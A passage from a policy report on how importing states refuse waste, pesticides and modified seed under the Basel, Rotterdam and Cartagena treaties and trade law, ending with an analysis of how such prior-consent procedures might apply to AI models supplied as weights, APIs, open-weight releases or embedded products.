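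Brazil lost because of how it applied the ban. It had exempted its partners in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, after Uruguay won a case before a Mercosur tribunal. Brazilian courts had also let local companies import used tyres to retread, although those tyres created the same kind of waste. The original panel had accepted the Mercosur exemption because few tyres came in under it. The Appellate Body disagreed because the reason for the exemption had nothing to do with health.

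Brazil could comply by making the ban more consistent. In 2009 its Supreme Federal Court ruled against imports of used tyres, and the government told the WTO that it now refused licences for used and retreaded tyres from every country, so EU companies still could not sell retreaded tyres to Brazil even though the EU had won the case.

### Mexico's restrictions on modified maize

Mexico had a weaker case. Its February 2023 decree banned modified maize in dough and tortillas and ordered its gradual replacement in animal feed and industrial products for human consumption. The United States, whose largest maize customer is Mexico, challenged the decree in August 2023 under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA). The USMCA's chapter on health measures sets tests much like those in the SPS Agreement.

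On 20 December 2024 the panel upheld all seven American claims, according to the US Trade Representative's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*. One reason was that Mexico had not based its restrictions on relevant international standards, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Mexico Bans the Cultivation of Genetically Modified Corn* explains. Mexico had also not carried out an adequate risk assessment.

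Mexico's failure to do its own risk assessment was particularly damaging because it had a reasonable argument for doing one. Mexicans eat much more maize than Americans do, often with little processing, so an American assessment might underestimate their exposure. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine, but suggested that Mexico address them through a proper assessment.

Mexico also wanted to protect native maize. After the ruling, its economy ministry maintained that the measures were consistent with public health and Indigenous rights, Opportimes reported. But restricting food was an awkward way to protect native crops, because a ban on modified maize in tortillas doesn't stop a farmer from planting kernels sold as feed.

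Mexico withdrew the restrictions in early February 2025, days after President Trump threatened a 25 per cent tariff on all imports from Mexico (Agri-Pulse, *Mexico formally repeals GE corn import ban*). But President Claudia Sheinbaum had already indicated she would comply, so the threat may have made little difference.

In March 2025 Mexico amended its constitution to ban the planting of genetically modified maize, whether the seed is foreign or Mexican. The country can still import modified grain. This resembles the Cartagena Protocol's distinction between seed and grain, and it deals more directly with the threat to native varieties. Mexico might still need scientific evidence to support the ban if an exporting government challenged it.

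### What a refusing state would have to show

A government that wants its refusal to survive a legal challenge should decide within a reasonable time and keep a record of its reasons. To refuse a modified crop, it needs either an assessment of that crop or a provisional measure backed by real efforts to learn more. To refuse waste, it would probably have to show under the GATT that the refusal helps protect health or the environment and that a milder rule wouldn't work as well.

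A refusal must also be consistent. If Kenya refused South African maize while a Kenyan institute sold farmers a variety with the same gene, the refusal would look like protection for a local seller. The Rotterdam Convention already applies a similar rule to parties that refuse a listed chemical.

Malaysia's decision to accept plastic waste only from Basel parties would be a harder case. It treats American waste differently from identical Japanese waste, and the United States could call that discrimination. But Malaysia could answer that Basel parties must take back illegal shipments, while the treaty places no such duty on the United States. That reason relates to the harm Malaysia wants to prevent, a link Brazil could not show for its Mercosur exemption. The answer would be less convincing for clean, sorted plastic, which mostly falls outside Basel.

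Trade law therefore makes refusal harder, especially for governments with few scientists. A threatened complaint could also persuade a small country to accept an import without any ruling, and such cases would be hard to count. Consent treaties can allow broader grounds for refusal than trade law does, so a government might follow a treaty correctly and still have difficulty defending its refusal at the WTO.

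No WTO ruling appears to have struck down a refusal made under Basel, Rotterdam or Cartagena. The European halt and bans rested on EU law and began before the Cartagena Protocol took effect. Brazil was not refusing waste under Basel, and the ruling on Mexican maize came from a USMCA panel. Several governments complained about China's waste ban, but none brought a WTO case against it. An exporting government that has joined a consent treaty has already accepted the importing state's right to refuse, which may make it reluctant to sue. A new case might not produce a final ruling, because the Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, and a government that loses before a panel can often block the ruling by appealing.

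## Grounds on which an importing state may refuse

Only one of the three consent treaties requires a government to base a refusal on a risk assessment, though trade law may also require it. An importing state can refuse waste under the Basel Convention without giving a reason. Under the Rotterdam Convention, it can refuse a listed chemical for any reason, provided it applies the same ban to its own producers. The Cartagena Protocol requires a government that refuses modified seed to assess the risks and explain its decision in writing.

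### What each treaty asks of a refusing state

Article 6 of the Basel Convention lets an importing state refuse a shipment and doesn't mention reasons. The state must send a copy of its final answer to the other governments concerned, but that answer can be a one-line refusal. Article 4(1) also lets a state ban a whole category of waste and only requires it to inform the other parties.

The Basel Convention limits a state's freedom to consent more than its freedom to refuse. Under Article 4(2)(g), in the text published by InforMEA, a party must prevent an import if it has reason to believe that the importer will not manage the waste in an environmentally sound way. If officials know that a recycling plant's storage tanks leak, they must turn away a shipment of tarry refinery residue, even if the plant's owner and the finance ministry both want it.

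A government can also refuse foreign residue even if domestic refineries send identical residue to the same plant. The preamble supports this difference in treatment, since it states that countries should dispose of waste where they produce it, as far as is compatible with sound and efficient management. A country has to dispose of its own waste somewhere, and doing so doesn't oblige it to accept waste from other countries.

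The Rotterdam Convention calls for slightly more explanation. Under Article 10(6), a final decision "should" come with a description of the laws or administrative measures behind it (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals*, 2004). A government could comply by citing its pesticides act, without saying why it considers the chemical unacceptable.

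The main restriction is Article 10(9). A state that refuses carbosulfan must at the same time prohibit imports from every other source, including countries outside the treaty, and stop local companies from making it for domestic use. If it accepts carbosulfan only on certain conditions, it must apply the same conditions to all imports and to local production for domestic use. The rule seems to cover temporary refusals too, because Article 10(9) refers to all the decisions that Article 10 allows. It does not cover production for export, so a government could refuse imports of carbosulfan as too dangerous and still let a local company make it and sell it abroad.

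Under the Cartagena Protocol, a government's written reasons matter if the company challenges the decision under the importing country's law or later asks for a review, according to an explanatory guide from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN).

The requirements are looser for grain. The protocol doesn't require a government to give reasons when it refuses grain under its own law. Only a developing country that uses the protocol's substitute for such a law must assess the risks first. Exporters kept grain out of advance informed agreement, which also left importing states freer in how they justify refusing it.

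### One government, four reasons

Suppose Toruna, an invented farming country, has joined all three treaties. A foreign refinery wants to send Toruna tarry residue for recycling, the government has to publish an import response on the pesticide carbosulfan, and a company has applied to sell Toruna's farmers caterpillar-resistant maize seed. The government considers four possible reasons for refusing each import.

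| Reason for refusing | Residue (Basel) | Carbosulfan (Rotterdam) | Maize seed (Cartagena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven toxicity | Allowed, and compulsory if the plant can't manage the residue soundly | Allowed, with equal treatment | Allowed, with a risk assessment and reasons |
| Uncertain harm | Allowed | Allowed, with equal treatment | Allowed under Article 10(6), but how much assessment it requires is unclear |
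| Protection of local farmers | Allowed | Allowed, with equal treatment | Only for effects that arise through biodiversity, and the weight they can carry is disputed |
| Public opposition | Allowed | Allowed, with equal treatment | Not enough by itself on the protocol's wording |

The table covers only the consent treaties and leaves out trade law.

### Toxicity and uncertain harm

Proven toxicity is the easiest reason to defend, but Cartagena's wording still leaves room for dispute. Suppose trials show that the maize kills a butterfly found only in Toruna. Article 16(2) requires measures based on a risk assessment "to the extent necessary to prevent adverse effects". Toruna could read this as a duty to do enough to save the butterfly, while the company could read it as a limit and argue that keeping the maize away from the butterfly's habitat would suffice.

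Suppose instead that the maize harms no wildlife but its pollen gives farm workers allergies. The Convention on Biological Diversity's text of the protocol refers to adverse effects on biodiversity, "taking also into account risks to human health". On a narrow reading, a danger to people matters only alongside a danger to biodiversity. IUCN's guide lists human health separately when it discusses the protocol's objective, which supports a broader reading. It would also be strange if Toruna could refuse the maize to protect a butterfly but not to protect farm workers, as the narrow reading implies.

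When the harm is uncertain, Toruna can again refuse under Basel without giving evidence. Its duty to prevent unsound management also applies when it has "reason to believe" the waste will be managed unsoundly, which is less than proof, so serious doubts about a plant could oblige it to refuse. Under Rotterdam, Toruna can refuse carbosulfan temporarily and ask the secretariat to help evaluate it.

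Under Article 10(6) of Cartagena, a government may restrict or refuse the import of a modified organism to avoid possible harm, even if it lacks enough scientific information to know how much harm the organism might do. IUCN describes precaution as one of the most contentious issues in the negotiations, and the resulting provision as one of the most explicit precautionary rules in any environmental treaty.

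Toruna would still have to identify a possible harm. It could refuse because nobody has tested the maize on its native bees, but probably not just because genetic modification is new.

It is less clear whether Toruna must complete a risk assessment first. Article 15 requires one for every decision on seed, but Toruna may not have enough data for one. According to IUCN's guide, Article 10(6) is relevant both when an assessment leaves doubts and when there is too little information to carry one out. The company could reply that Toruna should have required it to supply the missing data, as the protocol allows. Toruna would be safest if it recorded what it had assessed and which data were missing.

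Unlike the WTO's rule on provisional measures, Article 10(6) doesn't expressly require Toruna to look for the missing data. But the company can ask for a review once it has tested the bees, and Toruna must then answer with reasons.

### Protecting local farmers

Suppose Toruna's farmers sell rapeseed oil as factory fuel, and cheap oil recovered from the residue would undercut them. Article 6 of the Basel Convention lets the government refuse the residue to protect the farmers. An exporter might object that Article 4(11) allows additional requirements "in order better to protect human health and the environment", and that protecting farmers' incomes is not such a purpose. That argument seems weak, because refusing a shipment is not an additional requirement.

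Rotterdam's equal-treatment rule, Article 10(9), makes some protectionism difficult. If a factory in Toruna made carbosulfan, the government couldn't protect it by refusing foreign carbosulfan, because it would also have to end the factory's domestic sales. But suppose Toruna's farmers grow pyrethrum, a daisy used to make a competing insecticide. The government could refuse carbosulfan to increase demand for pyrethrum. The rule wouldn't prevent this, because it applies only to the refused chemical, not to its substitutes.

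Article 26 of the Cartagena Protocol lets governments consider some social and economic effects when they decide on imports. Most developing countries wanted social and economic effects to be a basis for these decisions. Most developed countries wanted to leave them out, arguing that they were a domestic matter and hard to quantify. The compromise covers only effects that arise from a modified organism's impact on biodiversity, especially with regard to the value of biodiversity to indigenous and local communities. Countries that feared new trade barriers also insisted that any use of Article 26 be consistent with a government's other international obligations.

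If large farms in Toruna planted the maize and their bigger harvests pushed down prices, small farmers might go bankrupt. Article 26 wouldn't cover that loss, because it would come from the market. But if the maize crossed with traditional varieties that small farmers breed and sell, their loss would result from the maize's effect on biodiversity, and Toruna could consider it when deciding whether to import the maize.

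The two cases are harder to separate than they look. Farmers who buy the new seed may stop planting traditional varieties, which could disappear even if no pollen reached them. Toruna could argue that this is an impact on biodiversity and so count the lost income. Exporters would probably say that the farmers' choices, not the organism, caused the loss. On Toruna's reading, a government could bring many ordinary economic effects under Article 26.

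It is also unclear how much weight these effects can carry. Article 26 says that governments may take them "into account", which could mean that they can only supplement risk as a reason for refusal. IUCN's guide suggests that a government could cite Article 26 as the treaty basis for a decision that rests on these effects, but notes that the article doesn't explain how to take them into account.

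Governments have considered social and economic effects in environmental decisions since the early 1970s, but doing so under the protocol has been difficult and contentious, according to *Socio-Economic Considerations under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Catacora-Vargas, 2012). The parties now have guidance on assessing these effects. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Socio-economic considerations (Article 26)* (2022) describes this guidance as voluntary, so an exporter can't insist that Toruna follow it, and following it wouldn't prove that a refusal was lawful.

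### Public opposition

Toruna can refuse the residue because voters object, even if its own engineers consider the plant safe. It can refuse carbosulfan for the same reason if it applies the rule equally. Neither treaty requires it to ask the public before deciding.

Article 23(2) of the Cartagena Protocol requires governments to consult the public about decisions on modified organisms, in accordance with their own laws, and to publish the results. But the protocol does not make public opposition a sufficient reason to refuse an import. If most people in Toruna oppose modified maize but the risk assessment finds nothing wrong, the government has no clear basis in the protocol for refusing the maize.

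Consultation can still affect the decision by producing evidence. Villagers may know of a wild relative of maize that the company's scientists missed, which belongs in the risk assessment. They may also explain that a traditional variety has a place in their ceremonies, which could count under Article 26. IUCN suggests consulting communities that an import would directly affect as one way to apply that article.

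Toruna's parliament might also pass a separate law restricting the planting of all modified maize, wherever the seed came from. According to the guide, consent to an import doesn't necessarily cover what happens to the seed afterwards, and planting it may need its own approval. Article 2(4) lets governments protect biodiversity more strictly than the protocol requires, but only in ways consistent with its provisions and their other international obligations. An exporter might therefore still object to a law based only on public dislike.

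### Should a refusing state have to give reasons?

A government with few officials can use a veto much more easily if it doesn't have to give reasons. Two people in Toruna's environment ministry could refuse the residue in an afternoon. To refuse the maize, they would have to understand inserted genes, pollen and insects well enough to answer the company's scientists. They would also have to work quickly, because in IUCN's view a government that misses the 270-day limit has on the face of it broken the protocol.

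Cartagena's rule also gives a busy official a small incentive to approve an import. Any decision requires a risk assessment, but the official doesn't have to give written reasons for an unconditional approval.

Even a well-staffed government may have good reasons to refuse that it can't put in a letter. Toruna's officials might suspect that the plant's owner bribes inspectors but lack the evidence to accuse him. Basel lets them refuse the shipment on that suspicion.

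The same freedom makes abuse easier. A minister whose brother owns a competing plant could refuse the residue without the exporter or Toruna's voters learning why. An official could also refuse until the exporter paid a bribe. Even an honest refusal may rest on a misread laboratory result, which the exporter can't correct if nobody tells it the reason.

Written reasons let a company fix a problem, for example by testing the maize on native bees. They also help other governments. Parties to the Cartagena Protocol must put summaries of their risk assessments in its database, so a neighbouring country with the same bees could start from Toruna's work. Most of the effort falls on the first government to explain a refusal. A shared assessment could also make it easier for several small countries to resist pressure from an exporter.

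Rotterdam's equal-treatment rule discourages some abuse without requiring governments to explain their refusals. It places little burden on a country that doesn't make the chemical, and it has the most effect where a government has a local producer to protect. But it doesn't cover competing products, such as pyrethrum, and it wouldn't work for waste, because a country can't stop producing its own waste whenever it refuses another country's. A government that broke the rule might also face few consequences. The parties adopted a compliance procedure in 2019, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Text of the Convention*, but arbitration or a court case is compulsory only between parties that have both accepted it in advance.

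Whether a treaty should require states to justify a refusal probably depends on how many decisions they must make and what is lost when they refuse. Basel can require a separate decision for each shipment, and the exporting state can often treat the waste at home, so a written assessment every time would be a large burden for a fairly small gain. For a chemical on the Rotterdam list, the guidance document already contains other governments' reasons for restricting it, and a refusing state would often just repeat them. A decision under Cartagena can apply to an organism for years and may deny farmers a seed they want, so one careful explanation seems worth the effort.

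But that is a lot to ask of a ministry with no biologists. It would be fairer to let such a government refuse provisionally, with a one-page explanation of what it doesn't know, until the company has paid for an independent assessment. Article 10(6) may already allow this, but a small government would take a risk by relying on that reading against a large exporter.

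## How often importing states refuse

The consent treaties give governments wide freedom to refuse, but it is hard to tell from published figures how often they do, because most figures count responses without separating consents from refusals. Governments' failure to respond is much better documented than refusal, and for chemicals it is very common.

### Consent, conditions, refusal and silence

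When the Spanish company asks Peru to accept its banned weedkiller, Peru can agree, agree with conditions, refuse, or not reply. Statistics often merge these outcomes. A count of replies combines acceptances and refusals, while a count of exports that never took place would include refusals, unanswered requests and sales the company dropped for its own reasons.

Conditional consents are hard to classify too. If Peru allows only trained workers to spray the weedkiller, most of the sale may go ahead. If it demands a laboratory test that costs more than the cargo, the company will probably give up, even though the file still shows consent.

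An importing state's silence can't simply be counted as consent or refusal, because its legal effect varies. Under Basel, silence keeps waste out, but a European exporter of a chemical can ask for a waiver and may ship it even though nobody in the importing government agreed to take it.

### Import responses under Rotterdam

By June 2026, 58 of the Rotterdam Convention's 167 parties (about 35 per cent) had sent import responses for all 55 chemicals whose responses were due by July 2024. The other 109 were each missing at least one response, and ten of them had apparently never responded at all, according to the BRS Conventions. These figures don't show what share of all responses is missing, because one party might lack a single response and another fifty.

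At its first meeting, in November 2022, the treaty's compliance committee asked the secretariat to write to governments that never respond and ask what difficulties they faced (Rotterdam Convention, *Exports and imports of chemicals listed in Annex III*, 2024). Some progress continues, with 19 parties sending 95 responses in the first half of 2026.

The secretariat's summary of those figures doesn't divide the responses into consent, conditional consent and refusal. Calculating the share of each would require counting the entries in the Rotterdam Convention's *Database of Import Responses* and excluding any interim responses that contain no decision.

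Even an accurate count of refusals would need careful interpretation. The EU adopted five import decisions in 2020–2022, according to a Commission staff document published by the Council of the EU. It refused the insecticide phorate and the flame retardant HBCD, and accepted three other groups of chemicals with conditions. Both refusals followed bans already in EU law, so they don't show that officials looked at a proposed import and turned it down.

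Other refusals may come from a misunderstanding. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Curtain raiser* reports that many parties treat a Rotterdam listing as a ban. The treaty lets each government accept a listed chemical.

A refusal rate for the Rotterdam list would also give every chemical equal weight, even though refusing a pesticide that farmers use every season could stop hundreds of shipments and refusing one that no factory still makes prevents no sales.

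### Requests from European exporters

The EU's own scheme gives a better idea of what happens when an exporter wants to sell something, because it counts requests rather than standing decisions. EU countries processed 7,233 requests for consent in 2020–2022, up from 5,058 in the previous three years, according to the European Commission. Importing governments answered 58 per cent of them, up from 54 per cent. The number left unanswered still rose, from about 2,300 to about 3,000, because there were more requests.

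Exporters' requests to waive consent more than doubled between the two periods, from 571 to 1,328. Within the later period they fell each year, from 482 in 2020 to 406 in 2022, so requests may already have peaked. The totals don't show how many requests the authorities granted. In another 181 cases, down from 569 in the earlier period, exporters kept shipping after an earlier consent ran out while they waited for a new reply.

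The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs the system, registered 4,281 responses in 2020–2022, but its *Report on the operation of the Prior Informed Consent (PIC) Regulation 2023* (2023) does not state how many were refusals. The report mentions refusals mainly as one reason why ECHA rejected export notifications. ECHA rejected 119 notifications in 2022, many of them because they were duplicates or used the wrong form.

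Refusals could therefore make up anywhere from almost none to more than half of the 7,233 requests. If 420 of the replies were refusals, for example, the refusal rate would be 10 per cent of replies but less than 6 per cent of requests, so a published rate is hard to interpret unless it states which total it uses.

A researcher could probably get better figures by counting refusals in ECHA's public database, *Explicit Consents & Waivers*, if the entries show what each government answered. The database lists each request with the chemical, the two countries, the number of responses and a status.

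The EU doesn't publish much about its own answers either. In 2020 and 2021 it replied to 40 requests from governments for its consent to chemical exports. ECHA's *Report on the exchange of information under the PIC Regulation in 2020-2021* (2022) lists the chemicals, the exporting countries and the dates of the replies, but not whether the EU consented.

Some refusals also have no legal force. At the Rotterdam conference in 2022, importing governments raised concerns with ECHA about imports of chemicals they had refused. The chemicals were in Part 1 of the EU's list, for which exporters only have to give notice, so the governments had no veto under the EU scheme. A count of all refusals would still include these.

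### Why so many requests go unanswered

Much of the silence looks like delay or lost post rather than refusal. ECHA sent 4,785 first reminders and 3,410 second reminders over the three years, and in 17 per cent of cases the answer arrived after the first reminder. A government that meant its silence as a refusal would have had little reason to reply. Some governments, though, may stay silent because they don't want the chemical and see no need to write back.

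Many export notices may not reach the right person. Importing authorities acknowledged about 69 per cent of the notices that ECHA forwarded in those years, and the agency had to resend the rest. Contact details change often. The EU also groups disinfectants with pesticides, so a notice about a disinfectant may go to a country's pesticide office even though that country treats disinfectants as industrial chemicals.

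ECHA met more than 70 delegates from 37 countries at the 2022 conference, partly to find out why some authorities don't respond, and noted that they have limited capacity to answer. Delegates also had complaints, including inaccurate contact details for the companies that were supposed to be importing the chemicals, and an official who can't find the importer may have good reason not to consent.

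Some replies may not contain a decision. EU countries reported answers that were unclear, irrelevant or didn't address the question, so the 58 per cent is probably a little higher than the share of requests that importing governments decided.

### Approvals and prohibitions under Cartagena

The figures for refusals under the Cartagena Protocol are counts of countries, not decisions. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, in national reports from 145 parties, 21 said they had approved imports of modified organisms for release into the environment, while three reported prohibitions.

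The reports give numbers only for approvals, so they don't show that governments refuse one application in eight. A country that had prohibited one organism would look the same as one that had prohibited fifty. Five of the 21 also reported ten or more approvals each, and Mexico described issuing 86 release permits.

The approval figures are also less reliable than they appear. Costa Rica is listed as having five to nine approvals, but its comments describe two authorisations and four pending applications. Seven of Indonesia's nine approvals were for vaccines or animal medicine. Kenya considered three applications and approved two. The summary doesn't include an outcome for the third, which Kenya may have refused or still been considering.

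At least 121 of the 145 parties reported neither an approval nor a prohibition. Most of them had probably received no application to decide on, because seed companies are unlikely to pay for trials and paperwork in a country with a small market or a government that seems hostile.

The protocol's database does little to fill these gaps. Eighteen of the 21 countries with approvals had published none of them there, and none of the three countries with prohibitions had published those. The secretariat found that some governments had filed decisions under the wrong heading, so a few approvals may be there but hard to find. A neighbouring government that wanted to learn the reasons for the three prohibitions would have had to ask directly.

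### Objections to waste shipments

The Basel Convention should offer the clearest refusal rate, because each notice normally requires its own decision. But the answers go to the governments involved in the shipment, and the treaty's reporting rules don't clearly require anyone to count them.

Two duties in Article 13 of the Basel Convention come close to requiring states to report refusals. Parties must inform one another, through the secretariat, of decisions "not to consent totally or partially" to imports of waste, but this wording fits a general ban more naturally than the refusal of a single shipment. Parties must also report each year how much waste they exported and imported, but these totals exclude refused shipments because that waste never moves. Calculating a refusal rate would require knowing how many notices each authority received and how it responded to them.

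A refusal rate based on notifications could also look very different from one based on tonnes, because one refusal might stop a single drum or, under a general notification, a year of weekly lorry loads.

The 150 containers of plastic waste that Malaysia had sent back by January 2020 don't show how often states refuse consent, because the waste had already arrived and Basel's consent procedure didn't yet cover most such plastic. Greenpeace's 1988 finding that poor countries had rejected most of more than 50 proposed waste deals is closer to a refusal rate. But it predates the treaty, and campaigners were probably more likely to hear about deals that caused a row than ones that officials quietly signed.

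### What a low refusal rate could mean

Suppose better records showed that Toruna, the invented farming country, refused only two of every hundred requests. The simplest explanation would be that nearly all the cargo was acceptable, because exporters had learned what officials would reject and either stopped proposing it or improved the packaging and instructions before applying. The veto would then be working well even though Toruna seldom used it.

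But the worst exporters may never have asked for consent. The man who sent drums of chemical waste to Koko didn't ask for Nigeria's, and Indonesia's grain importers don't apply for safety assessments. If Toruna's officials saw only applications from honest exporters, their refusal rate would be low no matter how much hazardous cargo came in.

A general ban distorts the refusal rate in a different way. If Toruna refused 40 of 100 requests for mixed plastic one year and banned it the next, exporters would probably stop applying, and refusals would fall from 40 to none even though the policy had become stricter. Trade can also collapse with few or no refusals, as may have happened with European plastic waste exports to Turkey after they began to need consent.

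The most worrying explanation is that Toruna's officials approve imports they can't assess. They may have no toxicologist, or their minister may want the import fees. Some richer countries also have few staff for this work. National authorities in the EU reported between 0.05 and 3.25 full-time posts for running the chemical consent scheme, though their main job is handling exports. The lowest figure is about one working day a month.

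These explanations can all be true at once, and their importance probably differs between treaties. For chemicals, the unanswered requests and reminders suggest that weak capacity matters a great deal, though they are better evidence that it causes silence than that it causes careless approval. For modified seed, the large number of countries with no decisions suggests that companies choose carefully where to apply. For waste, refusals made through general bans, or mislabelled shipments that deserved refusal, could easily outnumber the refusals recorded in the consent files.

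A high refusal rate would be ambiguous too. Toruna might be refusing half the requests it receives because its officials are careful, because they are protecting a local company, or because exporters keep proposing shipments that no sensible government would accept.

### Records that would tell them apart

The most basic improvement would be a record of every request from arrival to outcome, with the dates, any conditions and the reason for a refusal. It should include withdrawals, because if a company drops its application after officials ask for a missing toxicity study, they have kept the product out but the count shows no refusal.

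Governments would then need to compare these records with a dated list of general bans. If requests fell right after a ban, that would suggest the ban replaced individual refusals, especially if requests to similar countries without a ban stayed steady.

Comparing how several countries answer requests for the same product could help identify weak authorities. If governments with laboratories usually refused a pesticide and governments without them usually accepted it, lack of expertise would be one likely reason, though the second group might also have worse pests or fewer alternatives. A stronger test would be to have independent experts reassess a random sample of approved files without knowing the original decision. If they would have refused 20 per cent of those files, the government's overall refusal rate of 2 per cent would be much less reassuring.

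Consent files don't record shipments whose exporters never asked for consent. To estimate how common these are, customs officers would have to open containers at random, including ones whose papers mention no waste, listed chemical or modified organism. The share found in ordinary inspections is probably too high, because officers choose containers that look suspicious.

Random inspections and expert reviews cost money, and the countries where they would be most useful can least afford them. Exporting governments could start more cheaply by publishing how importing governments respond to their requests. ECHA already keeps a record for each request that a European authority sends, so its next report could include how many importing governments agreed, agreed with conditions, refused or never replied.

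## Importer consent applied to AI models and services

A consent procedure can stop waste, pesticides and seed because they have to be physically shipped into the importing state. An AI model needs no shipment, and people in another country may be using it within minutes of its release. Whether importer consent could still work depends largely on how the company supplies the model.

No published proposal seems to apply the Basel, Rotterdam or Cartagena treaties to AI by name. Most borrow from other fields. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews plans based on nuclear safeguards, civil aviation and arms control. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue for a broad framework convention with specific duties where states already agree. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on treaties about health, tobacco and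 aviation, but warns against simply copying them, because AI's risks spread further and their limits are harder to define.

Oweke, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who has negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, objects that companies deploy AI across borders without being accountable to the people it affects. Cancer-detection software trained on patients in rich countries, for example, misdiagnoses patients elsewhere. His complaint is much like the one behind the consent treaties. A pesticide tested in Belgium and sprayed in Senegal raises a similar problem, and letting the importing state refuse the product is one possible answer to both.

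### Six requirements and four ways to supply a model

Consent to AI would need six things that the Basel procedure relies on when Toruna, the invented farming country, decides whether to accept a lorry load of refinery residue. These are an identifiable item, a moment of transfer, an exporter that a government can stop, usable information, an authority able to judge that information, and a way to undo the transfer.

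Suppose a foreign company develops a powerful model. The model could reach Toruna in several ways. A bank there might install the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in a local data centre. People might have API access, using the model over the internet while the weights stay on the company's computers. The company might publish the weights for anyone to download, making the model open-weight. A software firm might modify the model and build it into a product it sells in Toruna.

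| Requirement | Weights in a local data centre | API access | Open-weight publication | Modified model in a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable item | Yes, a particular file | Partly, since the company can change the model | Yes, until people modify it | Often hidden inside the product |
| Moment of transfer | When the company sends the file | When the company opens the service to Toruna | Publication, in every country at once | When the product goes on sale |
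| Exporter that a government can stop | Yes | Yes | Only before publication | The seller, but perhaps not the developer |
| Usable information | Officials can test a copy | Officials can test it online | Anyone can test a copy | The seller may know little about the original model |
| Authority able to judge it | Needs scarce experts | Needs them again after each major change | Needs scarce experts | Easier if the product has one narrow use |
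| Way to undo the transfer | Deletion, which is hard to verify | The company can end access | None | Recall, or an update if the seller can send one |

### Weights in a local data centre

Installing weights in Toruna is the closest of these to an ordinary shipment. Officials could test the file and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. They could then check that the bank had installed the version they approved.

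The company would probably send the file over the internet, so customs officers wouldn't see it arrive. Toruna would have to rely on the exporting state to stop the company, as Basel parties mostly do with waste.

The transfer is harder to reverse than a shipment of chemicals, because even if the bank deletes its copy, officials can't easily prove that nobody made another one first.

### API access

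With API access, the weights never enter Toruna, so a treaty would have to define what counts as the transfer. It would make more sense to require consent before the company opens the service to customers in Toruna than for each question a user types.

EU law already uses a definition of this kind, although it doesn't require consent. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists APIs, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications as ways of doing this. The law firm Freshfields adds copying a model onto a customer's own computers, so the definition covers all four ways of supplying a model.

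The company keeps control of the model under API access, so it can withhold the service or withdraw it later. It could refuse connections from internet addresses in Toruna. But a virtual private network can make a user appear to be in another country, and a foreign firm could buy access and resell it. Checking payment details and company registrations would catch some of these customers. A refusal would probably stop Toruna's hospitals and ministries from using the model, but not a determined criminal, who may be the user the government worries about most.

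The company can also change the model without renaming it, or connect it to new tools. Toruna's consent would then cover something its officials had never tested. Basel deals with a similar problem by requiring every load under a general notification to have the same characteristics. An AI treaty would need a rule on which changes require new consent.

Staged access could give officials time to test a model before its general release. Anthropic, an American AI company, gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners first, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If a treaty required companies to give importing governments this early access, Toruna could refuse the model while refusal was still effective. Without such a requirement, a company would have little reason to choose a small country's regulator as an early partner.

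### Open-weight publication

Importer consent fits open-weight publication badly. The weights become available everywhere at once, so requiring every government's consent would let any one of them stop publication worldwide. If each of 190 governments independently agreed 99 per cent of the time, all of them would agree only about 15 per cent of the time.

The treaty could instead require the company only to block downloads from Toruna. This would do very little, because someone elsewhere could download the weights and share them. Once enough people have the weights, there is no longer a single exporter to stop, and nobody can retrieve every copy.

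Open weights make independent testing easier, since a university in Toruna could examine a copy without the company's permission. But the results would come after release, too late for prior consent. A company could offer API access first and publish the weights months later, so that governments could object while it still held the only copies. This looks more like consultation than a veto for each importing state, because the company would still have to decide what to do if three governments objected and the rest did not.

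### A modified model inside a product

Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on medical scans and sells the result to hospitals in Toruna as cancer-detection software. The hospitals may not know which model the software uses. Even the firm may not know how the model was trained by its original developer, in which case it can't supply a complete file. A dishonest seller could also describe the product as ordinary software, much as exporters relabel waste as goods.

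Under EU law, the original developer of an AI model generally remains responsible for it when another company builds it into a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to the trade news site PPC Land. A company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is a poor measure of danger, because a little further training can remove a model's refusals to help with harmful requests.

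For a narrow product, though, Toruna may not need to understand the whole model. Its health ministry could test the software on scans from local patients and refuse it if it missed too many tumours. This resembles assessing modified maize under local conditions and directly addresses Oweke's complaint. But officials wouldn't learn much from the test about what the same model could do if somebody took it out of the product.

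### 270 days and seven weeks

The Cartagena Protocol's 270-day limit for a decision is long compared with the pace of AI development. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one index of what models can do. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models led the index in turn, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change five times while Toruna considered one application.

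If OpenAI had notified Toruna of GPT-5 on its release date, 7 August 2025, the deadline would have been 4 May 2026. GPT-5 lost its lead on the index 61 days after release. By the deadline, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

A refusal might also have had little effect by then. The Chinese company Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, and that model's score of 151 is too close to GPT-5's to rank the two confidently. The wait for a comparable open model may now be shorter, since Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

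The comparison exaggerates the problem a little. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is too small to be statistically reliable. Toruna would not have to assess every new leader, and its officials could decide before the 270-day limit. During a long review, they could also learn from problems in countries that had already admitted the model.

But a model is useful for defence as well as attack. If GPT-5 could find security flaws in software, delay would stop Toruna's banks from using it while attackers abroad could already use it against them. A seven-week deadline would reduce this harm. However, an office that can't assess a pesticide in nine months is unlikely to assess a general-purpose model in seven weeks, so the treaty's rule on silence would decide many cases.

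### Standing decisions by class of model

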